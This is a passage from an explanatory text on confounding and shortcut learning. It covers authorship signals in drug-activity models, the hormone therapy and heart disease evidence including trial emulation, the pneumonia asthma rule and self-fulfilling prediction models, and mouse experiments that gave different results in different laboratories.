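Blevins and Quigley conclude that much of the apparent skill at predicting drug activity could come from learning which laboratories work on what. The first half of their experiment shows convincingly that a program can recognise chemists, but the second half is weaker than it appears in the table.

One difficulty is that the author guess is computed from the molecule's structure. To test how much of the structure it retains, the researchers tried to recover single entries of a fingerprint from the author probabilities, and achieved a median AUROC of about 0.9. They take this as a sign that public drug data cover a narrow range of chemists' styles. But it also means that the "author-only" model was given a good description of the molecule. Its input was in effect a list of 1,815 resemblances to known families of molecules, which is useful chemical information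 whoever made them. One could check whether authorship matters by replacing the authors with arbitrary groups of similar molecules, much as Li and colleagues replaced the brain codes with random numbers. If these groups predicted activity equally well, the model's success would not depend on authorship.

The comparison model is also weak. Its AUROC of 0.656 is not far above chance, and the researchers chose a simple model on purpose. Matching it with author guesses doesn't show that a better model would rely on authors. The comparison may have been slightly uneven too. The activity model used a 1,024-entry fingerprint, half as long as the one used for the author guesses. And the researchers trained the author classifier once but drew five new splits for the activity models, so the classifier's training data probably included some of the molecules in the later validation sets.

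Splitting by scaffold is not a very strict test, because two molecules can have different scaffolds and still be very similar. *UMAP-based clustering split* compared four ways of dividing data on cancer cells, using 8,400 trained models, and found scaffold splits only slightly harder than random ones.

Blevins and Quigley also have a commercial interest in the question. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* explains that they founded Leash Bio, a company that makes and tests molecules by the million to avoid depending on published data. The essay, which is sympathetic to them, adds that two molecules by the same author are barely more alike, by the usual measure of similarity, than two by different authors, so removing similar molecules from the test set might not remove the author signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chemist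 who made ten unrelated series of near-identical molecules would produce the same result, since only about a tenth of the pairs would come from the same series.

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) repeated the two-stage test on five problems in materials science. The test predicted the author, journal and year of publication from a material's chemistry, then predicted the material's properties from those guesses. For solar cells, it identified the most efficient tenth of materials with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for a model that used the chemistry directly. A program that always answered "no" would also be right about 90% of the time, so the match is less striking than it looks. Jablonka warns that the results depend on the measure.

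For battery capacity, predictions from the guessed publication details were no better than always predicting the average. For the colour of light-emitting molecules, they were better than the average but worse than predictions from the chemistry. Jablonka got much the same result for colour with the true authors, journals and years. Unlike the guesses, those details aren't computed from the structure, so this is better evidence that the source alone can predict a property.

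### Leaving out authors and laboratories

A model that could have based its predictions on the author's identity may not have done so, and it may still work on molecules from a new laboratory. Training on some authors' molecules and testing on others' would check this directly. Blevins and Quigley recommend this test but report no results from it.

Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, did split data by author, but for a different task, predicting what a chemical reaction produces. Their model's first answer was right 65% of the time when they split the reactions at random, 58% when they kept each document's reactions together, and 55% when they kept each author's reactions together. The random split therefore overstated accuracy on new authors' reactions, though the model kept most of its accuracy. The drop need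 not come from recognising authors, because one document often contains many variations on a single reaction, and a model can do well on one variation after seeing the others.

For drug activity, the closest results come from splitting the data by assay, a particular laboratory test of many molecules. In *DrugOOD* (2022), AUROC fell from 0.896 on new molecules from the training assays to 0.720 on molecules from other assays. Training methods meant to cope with such changes did no better than ordinary training. Assays differ in the protein they test as well as in the laboratory, and the test set consisted of the smallest assays, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the change of laboratory.

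More reassuringly, *Industry-scale application and evaluation of deep learning for drug target prediction* reports that models trained on public data kept their predictive power "to a large degree" on drug companies' internal data. This would be hard to explain if the models worked mainly by recognising academic chemists. Moving to company data still causes other problems. *Identifying Differences in the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Off-Targets* found that ChEMBL contains far too many active compounds for some purposes, probably because academic projects aim for active compounds and journals prefer positive results. A model trained on few inactive compounds is poorly prepared to screen for unwanted effects, where a company hopes that most compounds will be inactive.

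Cropsal and Mercado (2026), in *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?*, tested whether a program could predict which compounds visibly change cells without simply killing them. Their best model scored an AUROC of 0.705 on unfamiliar kinds of molecule and 0.709 on laboratories it had not trained on. These scores show no sign of a collapse in new laboratories, although the test does not isolate the effect of the laboratory, because compounds and conditions differed too. One likely reason is that the labels were not nested. The laboratories had both active and inactive compounds, so recognising a laboratory would have helped little in predicting whether a particular compound was active. The model was also simple, and most of its success came from how readily a compound dissolves in fat.

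Results for cancer drugs fall in between. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (2025) trained models on one collection of experiments with cancer cells and tested them on others. The better models kept part of their predictive ability. Differences in how the laboratories ran their experiments probably account for some of the loss.

A model trained on one data source can also fail on another even when the reverse works. *The Challenges of PROTAC Permeability Prediction* (2026) examines how easily PROTACs, drugs that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, pass through membranes. A model trained on an existing database ranked newly collected compounds barely better than chance, with a correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual order. A model trained only on the new compounds ranked those in the database with a correlation of 0.80, almost matching the 0.82 of the database's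 own model. If each model had just learned to recognise its source, both should have failed. The paper attributes the difference to the old database's narrow range of molecules, which the new collection includes.

Testing a model on sources it wasn't trained on can show that its predictions fail to carry over, but not why. A source-only baseline, which predicts from the source of each sample, shows that the source could explain a good score, though the original model may still work on new sources. *Position*, a position paper on drug discovery, recommends routinely running such baselines. It calls them "misaligned baselines", a term that covers any model deliberately built to rely on the wrong information. A source-only baseline takes little effort to run if someone recorded where each sample came from.

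## Hormone therapy and heart disease: observation against a randomised trial

People usually choose whether to take a medicine. If those who take it are healthier to begin with, they will fall ill less often even if the medicine does nothing. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias. The best-known example is hormone therapy after the menopause, which many studies had linked to less heart disease.

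The ovaries produce much less oestrogen after menopause. Tablets that replace it relieve hot flashes and night sweats and slow bone loss. Women who still have a womb usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb's lining. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that yearly prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Part of the attraction was the apparent benefit to the heart. A 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies put the risk of coronary heart disease 30% lower in women taking oestrogen alone and 34% lower in women taking both hormones.

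### The Nurses' Health Study

Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study. In 1976, 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a questionnaire about their health and habits, and the researchers sent them another every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, by Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, followed 70,533 of them from menopause until as late as 1996. None had heart disease at the start, and 1,258 later had a heart attack or died of coronary disease.

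After adjustment for age alone, women currently taking hormones had these events at 0.54 times the rate of women who had never taken them. Current users were leaner and smoked less, and adjusting for this and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease*, an earlier report on the same nurses, had given a figure of 0.56.

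Grodstein and colleagues had considered healthy-user bias. They argued that nurses all know about health care and have access to it, and they had found few differences in diet, exercise or medical screening between users and non-users. The results were almost identical when they looked only at women who saw a doctor regularly, or only at women with no known risk factors. They concluded that lifestyle probably did not explain the association.

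They also estimated that if 100,000 women aged 55 to 59 took hormones, there would be 55 fewer cases of heart disease and stroke a year, or 21 fewer if the women took both hormones. This is a prediction about an intervention, and as with the man's diary, it is reliable only if the researchers have recorded all the confounders.

### The trial

The Women's Health Initiative tested the combined treatment in a randomised trial. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that the trial enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a womb, between 1993 and 1998. It randomly assigned each woman to a placebo or a daily dose of 0.625 milligrams of oestrogens and 2.5 milligrams of a progestin. In 2002, the trial's safety board recommended stopping it early because of an increase in breast cancer.

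Heart disease had also increased, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). A hazard ratio compares the rates of new cases in two groups among people who have not yet had one. Of the 8,506 women in the hormone group, 164 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 122 of the 8,102 in the placebo group. The yearly rates were about 37 and 30 cases per 10,000 women. Strokes rose by a similar amount, with a hazard ratio of 1.41.

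Seven extra cases in 10,000 is a small risk for any one woman, and the lower end of the interval is barely above 1, so the trial is not strong evidence that hormones harm the heart. It is much stronger evidence against the expected benefit, because even the lower end is far above 0.61. A companion trial, which gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, also found no protection for the heart.

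### How chance removes confounders that nobody recorded

Suppose 30% of the women who enrolled had a gene that protects the heart, and nobody knew the gene existed. The random assignment did not depend on the gene, so a woman who had it was as likely to end up in one group as in the other, and about 30% of each group would have it. With some 8,300 women in each group, the two shares would differ by less than 1.4 percentage points in 19 trials out of 20. With 50 women in each group, they could easily differ by 15 points.

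The same reasoning applies to income, diet, anxiety and anything else that was true of the women before they were randomised, so nobody has to list or measure these factors. The groups can still differ by chance, and the confidence interval allows for that.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the moment of assignment, but researchers can spoil this before or after. A doctor who can find out which treatment comes next may delay enrolling a frail woman until the next one is a placebo. Trials therefore conceal each assignment until the patient has joined. They also use placebos so that nobody diagnoses or treats the two groups differently, the same precaution Pfungst took by hiding the cards.

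Some patients also stop taking their tablets. Researchers usually still analyse them in their original group, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the estimated effect. If a drug raised the rate of heart attacks by 50% and half the women assigned to it never took it, the hazard ratio would be about 1.25. Counting only the women who kept taking their tablets would bring confounding back, because women don't stop at random.

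Finally, the researchers have to find out what happened to everyone. If women who felt unwell on hormones dropped out and nobody recorded their heart attacks, hormones would look safer than they are. The Women's Health Initiative did this well, at least for deaths. *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* reports that the researchers traced more than 98% of the women in the two hormone trials over 18 years. In that time, 27.1% of the women assigned to hormones died, compared with 27.6% of those assigned to placebo.

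### Why healthy users are only part of the explanation

Healthier women choosing hormones probably explains only part of this episode, though many people give it as the whole explanation. Adjusting for weight, smoking and other risk factors moved the nurses' figure from 0.54 to 0.61. But healthy habits protect against strokes as well as heart attacks, and the nurses taking both hormones still had 45% more strokes than women who had never taken hormones, close to the 41% increase in the trial. A bias large enough to hide a rise in heart disease should probably have hidden some of the rise in strokes too.

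How the researchers grouped the women also mattered, because the extra heart disease in the trial appeared mainly in the first year. The researchers compared current hormone users with women who had never taken hormones, and about 85% of the users' follow-up time came from women who had taken them for at least two years. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were mostly missing among the users. If a nurse started hormones just after returning one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next, the study counted her as a non-user, based on her earlier answer.

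An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose that 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women do not, and that 100 women in each group will have a heart attack within ten years with or without hormones. Without hormones, there are ten attacks a year. With hormones, some attacks come sooner, so there are 20 a year for the first two years and 7.5 a year after that. The hormones have only done harm, by bringing heart attacks forward. But a study that starts counting in the third year will find 60 attacks among users and 80 among non-users, so hormones will seem to cut the risk by a quarter.

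Observational studies of hormone therapy can suffer from prevalent-user bias, which Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, calls "the most important bias you may have never heard of". It arises when a study includes women who have already got through the first years of treatment without a heart attack. That history is not a confounder, because it does not influence who starts taking hormones, and adjusting for weight or smoking does not remove the bias.

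### Imitating the trial with the nurses' data

The remedy is to analyse the records as if they came from a trial. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, use the term "target trial" for the randomised experiment that would answer the question. The researcher specifies who could join it, what the treatments would be and when follow-up would begin, then looks for the nearest equivalent in the records.

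Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study to match the design of the Women's Health Initiative as closely as they could. They divided the nurses' records into a series of imitation trials. In each one, they split the eligible women into those starting combined hormones and those not starting them, and counted heart disease in both groups from that point. They kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. They also estimated the effect of staying on the treatment by giving more weight to women who resembled those who had dropped out or switched.

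| Women and period | Hazard ratio by original group (95% interval) | Hazard ratio allowing for adherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, first two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| All, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Started later | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The overall figures no longer show the large benefit, and there is a sign of early harm. This result is much closer to the trial's, and it came from data on the same women, with no new measurements of their health.

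The last two rows suggest another reason for the disagreement. The nurses mostly started hormones around menopause. The women in the trial were 63 on average, and *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* notes that most joined more than ten years after menopause. If hormones are safer for the heart when women start early, time since menopause is an effect modifier, and the trial and the cohort could both be correct for the women they studied. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the gap between the two studies.

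These results call for caution because every interval in the table includes 1, the researchers knew what the trial had found before they chose how to imitate it, and they still had to adjust for recorded confounders. But the Women's Health Initiative allowed a separate check, because it also followed a large group of women who had made their own choices about hormones. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues compared these women with those in the trial, and the gap shrank when they allowed for how long ago each woman had started hormones.

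### The dispute over age

Researchers still disagree about the timing hypothesis, the idea that hormones protect the heart if a woman starts taking them soon after menopause. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* argues for it, citing pooled trials in which younger women on hormones had 32% fewer coronary events. Supporters also cite a Danish trial of 1,006 healthy women with an average age of 49.7, described in NEJM Clinician. Over about ten years, 16 women on hormones died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 33 of those not taking them. But the trial used no placebo, so everyone knew who was taking hormones, and 49 events are too few to measure the effect precisely.

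Other results fit the hypothesis less well. *Hormone Therapy Use and Risk of Chronic Disease* (2017) again compared the nurses with the women in the trial, this time at the same ages and on the same tablets. For women in their fifties, the two studies agreed closely on most diseases, but not on heart attack. Age therefore does not fully explain why the two studies disagreed about heart attacks.

Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, used Swedish national registers to imitate 138 trials, one starting each month from July 2007 to December 2018. The 919,614 women were aged 50 to 58 and had not taken hormones for at least two years. Over the next two years, those who started combined tablets had a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.21 (1.00 to 1.46), and their risk of blood clots in the veins was 1.6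 to 2 times as high. The study adjusted for age, education, region and several kinds of medication, but not for smoking or weight. Healthy-user bias would have made hormones look safer, so it cannot explain an increase. But two years is too short to rule out a later benefit, and women with severe symptoms may already have been at higher risk.

Settling the question would take a very large trial, because heart disease is rare soon after menopause. Among nurses aged 50 to 54 who had never taken hormones, there were 114 coronary events a year for every 100,000 women. At that rate, there would be fewer than 60 events in a five-year trial of 10,000 women. Even if the treatment and placebo groups had identical event rates, the confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.6 to 1.7.

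### The warning labels

After the Women's Health Initiative, hormone products in the United States carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, about heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia. On 10 November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to remove these statements from the box. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* reports that the new labels would suggest starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The agency approved the first six new labels in February 2026. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) notes that oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a warning about cancer of the womb's lining.

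OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary called the old label outdated and that some doctors supported him. Critics objected to the process because the agency had heard from an invited panel in July, most of whose members favoured the change, instead of putting the evidence before a formal advisory committee.

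The old warning was based on results from women who were 63 on average but was applied to everyone, so it was a poor guide for a woman of 51 with severe hot flashes. Evidence that the risk is small for younger women does not show that hormones protect them, and the Swedish results suggest some added risk even for women in their fifties. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review from June 2026, reports that medical societies still do not recommend hormones for preventing heart disease.

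### How often imitation trials agree with real ones

The nurses' data are one case, and the researchers already knew the answer. The FDA-funded project RCT-DUPLICATE tried the same approach on 32 trials of other drugs. Wang and Schneeweiss describe the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team used American insurance records and registered each plan publicly before looking at the outcomes. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, then paired patients on different drugs whose probabilities were nearly equal.

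| Agreement with the real trial | All 32 | 16 closest imitations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database result inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

These figures are probably better than a typical observational study would achieve, because the RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials it could imitate well with insurance records, and divided the imitations into closer and looser ones after the main analysis. Cancer registries have a poorer record. An attempt to reproduce 141 trials with the American National Cancer Database found that the hazard ratios agreed in only 56% to 70% of the analyses. More impressively, the RCT-DUPLICATE team registered its plans and produced its results for two trials before the trials' own results were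 public, and both matched on every measure of agreement.

A database study can differ from the trial it imitates without being wrong. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the database imitation gave 1.13, and both results were statistically significant. But patients in the trial had to stop their usual medicines on the day of randomisation, which can itself bring on attacks. Doctors do not normally require this, so the trial and the database study may have measured different things.

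Some of the other failures also look like the healthy-user problem. Most of the 32 trials compared two active drugs, whose users tend to be similar. Ten used a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebo users, so the team substituted patients starting a different drug that should not affect the outcome. In three trials of diabetes drugs, the substitute was much cheaper than the newer drug being tested, and the team expected its users to be poorer in ways the records did not capture. All three imitations made the newer drug look better than the trial had: 0.90 instead of 1.02, 0.89 instead of 0.98, and 0.81 instead of 1.00. Comparing hormones with no treatment is even harder, because the women in the comparison group have not started any drug.

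## Asthma and pneumonia: when the hidden variable is the treatment

In the hormone studies, researchers wanted to know what a treatment did, and unrecorded differences between the women confounded the results. In a 1990s project on pneumonia, researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, and the hidden variable was the treatment.

Many people with pneumonia recover at home on antibiotics, and hospital care costs far more. A group centred on the University of Pittsburgh hoped a computer model could identify patients whom doctors could safely send home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. The models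 included a neural network, a program that produced if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics. The 46 available variables included age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma.

All eight models did well. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model ranked safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Their performance was so similar that the researchers estimated they would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from any one of the others.

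### The rule about asthma

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-writing program. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. When the researchers counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm, the program labelled 35% of the test patients low risk, and 1% of those patients died.

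The program also learned from one of the project's data sets that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Neither of these two papers mentions that rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, and Caruana had worked on the project. The rule contradicted medical knowledge but described a real pattern in the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

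They give no figures for who received which care, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. The records would also fit a different explanation, that doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, so the asthma patients in the database were less ill to begin with. Either way, the rule is a bad reason to send someone with asthma home.

The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team decided against using them on patients. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew ways to correct it, but they worried about other patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

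This choice probably reduced accuracy less than it seems. Caruana and colleagues report AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on a second data set. But in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), the same kind of logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 of those patients, and dropped to 0.77 only when trained on all 1,601. The rule-writing program scored 0.85, which was not significantly different from the network.

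### A correct forecast and a dangerous guide

Suppose that a hospital treats 10,000 people with pneumonia, 1,000 of whom have asthma. These death rates are invented:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Without asthma | not used | 10% | 12% |

Doctors put 900 of the asthma patients in intensive care and 100 on an ordinary ward, and 45 + 15 = 60 of them die. Everyone else goes to an ordinary ward, where 900 of the 9,000 die. A model with no record of the care will therefore forecast a 6% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Writing c for the kind of care,

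P(death | asthma) = Σ_c P(death | asthma, c) P(c | asthma) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.06

The forecast is correct, and it would pass a held-out test, or an external test at any hospital that treats asthma patients the same way. A manager could use it to estimate next year's deaths. But if the hospital starts sending home everyone with a forecast below 8%, all 1,000 asthma patients go home and 200 of them die. The 6% forecast depended on P(c | asthma), the care that people with asthma usually got, and acting on the forecast changed that care.

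Intensive care lies on the path from asthma to survival, much as the questioner's head movement lay between the question and Hans's answer. It does not cause asthma, so it is not a confounder here. Retraining the model would not solve the problem. The new records would show a 20% death rate for patients with asthma, so the hospital would admit them again. Their death rate would then fall back to 6%, and after the next retraining the hospital would send them home again.

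Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that a model trained only on hospital patients learns the risk of dying in hospital. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues openly assumed that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. The asthma rule is a counterexample.

The second data set included people treated at home, but the assumption remained. The outcome was death within 30 days, a severe complication or certain emergencies requiring intensive care. The network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had such an outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, of whom five also had one. The hospitals could have avoided 114 admissions without any harm if the 132 of the 394 who had been in hospital would have done just as well at home. On that assumption, Cooper and colleagues (2005) estimated that similar results across American emergency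 departments would save almost $1.5 billion a year. They argued that the low risk threshold and the many recorded characteristics made the assumption more believable, but those characteristics do not help if hospital care kept the patients well.

The same data provide better evidence for admitting some of the patients whom doctors treated at home. The network would have admitted 18 of them, and three of those 18 had a severe outcome. The sample is small, but these outcomes did follow treatment at home.

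### Reading and editing a model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the first data set with a kind of model that people can read and correct. An additive model gives each characteristic its own score and adds up the scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Here p is the probability of death, and β₀ sets the average risk. Each f can be drawn as a graph. For age, the score was about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rose to about +0.35 for those over 85. The full model had 46 such graphs, plus ten for pairs of characteristics, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to interpret.

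The new model also gave asthma a negative score. An expert can correct this by setting the score to zero or redrawing it as positive, without changing the other graphs. Suppose the other scores add up to −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure). The total of −2.5 corresponds to a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the asthma score restores the 10%, and changing it to +0.3 gives 13%.

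Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less safe. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs for the remaining variables can change when a correlated variable is removed. The records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a retrained model might attribute part of the benefit of intensive care to them.

An expert who edits the asthma score directly still needs outside knowledge to choose the right value, because the hospital records include nobody with asthma who stayed at home. Zero is a guess, and in the invented hospital the model would still estimate these patients' risk at home at half its true value. The edit would also probably lower the model's score on a held-out test, since the low death rate was real in that data, so anyone choosing between the two versions by test score would pick the dangerous, unedited one.

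A further weakness is that people correct only what looks wrong to them. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. The original project had not recognised either pattern. A score can be wrong without looking odd. If intensive care had reduced the asthma patients' death rate only to 11%, the model would have rated them slightly riskier than the others. A doctor would have found that reasonable, although 20% of them would still have died if sent home.

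In a 2017 talk, Caruana said that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however accurate it is. This is a sensible minimum. Expert review caught the asthma rule, but it cannot show that the remaining graphs are safe.

### Doctors' suspicions as data

Treatment can also enter a model through its inputs. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded result for a certain blood test had a lower predicted risk. This was probably because doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked well, so the model was partly using the doctors' judgement.

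*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

They also describe an early program from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. A warning is of little use after the doctor has already reacted. For an updated version, a similar restriction reduced the AUC only from 0.82–0.92 to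 0.80–0.90, so the problem does not affect every model equally. Yang and colleagues add that such a restriction changes which patients are in the test, so the drop does not measure exactly how much of the program's accuracy came from the doctors' actions.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In the invented hospital, someone would probably notice the mistake, because the patients ranked safest would start dying most often. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do harm while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

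In their example, a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer wants to treat fewer patients, and decides to keep the treatment for those most likely to survive six months. Its model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped most.

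Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. Under the new policy, 20 more people die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, the AUC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient records, so the work does not show how often this happens in practice. It also does not directly cover the pneumonia case, where care already depended on whether the patient had asthma.

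The opposite can also happen. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and drugs that prevent the fall, and the warning counts as a false alarm, so the program appears worse the better the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain a poor score for a sepsis program already in use.

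Checking calibration avoids some of this confusion. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. In the radiotherapy example, survival among people with fast tumours would drop to 20%, and the forecast would be clearly wrong. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect. A useful model should therefore become miscalibrated. If nothing else at the hospital has changed, survival above the forecast suggests that the model is helping, and survival below the forecast suggests that it is doing harm.

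Updating the model with new data can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital that reserves a scarce machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital denies the machine to a group whose predicted chance is 9%, all of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. The machine may improve, but the hospital will have no new records of how this group does with it.

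### Asking what would happen at home

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs two forecasts, one for each choice:

P(death | x, do(care = home)) and P(death | x, do(care = hospital))

Here x is everything known about the patient at the time. For the invented asthma patients, these would be 20% and 6%. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that follow a disease over time. Such models may forecast very well under existing care and still fail to predict the effects of changing it.

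This requires records of both the treatment and the confounders, such as how ill the patient looked. Without the confounders, intensive care may seem deadly because the sickest people get it. The records must also include similar patients who received each kind of care. The mouse skull collection lacked this kind of overlap, and so did the first pneumonia database, which had no patients treated at home.

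Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove the need to record the doctor's reasons. But Cooper and colleagues (1997) considered that unethical, because some severely ill people would be treated at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that some could consult the model and others could not. If the patients of doctors with access did at least as well, and more of them stayed at home, that would be evidence for using the model.

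Such a trial tests the model's effect on care directly, without requiring anyone to know why the model works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a version that randomises groups of caregivers. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials give the best evidence, but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Still, the 2005 pneumonia paper cites a trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors the output of a different mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

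A trial's result also depends on what doctors do with the model's recommendations. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the model's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the treatment the patient receives. They point out that two hospitals can follow the same share of recommendations and get very different results. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital follow 90% of the recommendations. If the 10% they reject are all the recommendations to send asthma patients home, 60 of the 1,000 asthma patients die, the same as before. If they reject 10% at random, 900 of the asthma patients go home and about 186 of the 1,000 die.

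## Randomised experiments that do not carry over to another laboratory

A pneumonia model could help patients at one hospital and harm them at another, depending on how doctors use it. Randomisation does not solve this problem because, although it makes the groups within a trial alike on average, everyone in the trial shares the same building, staff and routines, any of which may be an effect modifier. Biologists have studied the problem closely because they can send almost identical mice to several laboratories and run the same experiment in each.

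### The same mice in three laboratories

For *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek tested eight strains of mice at the same time in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. Several were inbred strains, whose members are nearly identical genetically, and one strain lacked a working copy of a particular gene. The laboratories used the same apparatus and procedures and matched many features of the animals' surroundings. According to the University at Albany's *Protocol Implementation*, the testers tested the mice in a partly random order and worked from cage numbers instead of strain names, though coat colour could reveal the strain.

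The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours the researchers measured. For some tests, though, the size of the difference depended on the laboratory. MacKay and Anholt (2007) list three such measures: ordinary activity, the increase in activity after an injection of cocaine, and behaviour in the elevated plus maze. This maze is a raised cross with walls along two arms, and researchers treat time spent on the open arms as a sign that a mouse is not anxious.

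According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, researchers had sometimes assumed that a laboratory would only raise or lower the scores of all strains together. If every mouse in Albany were slightly more active, a comparison between strains there would still hold in Edmonton. The experiment showed that this assumption is unsafe even when researchers try hard to make their laboratories alike.

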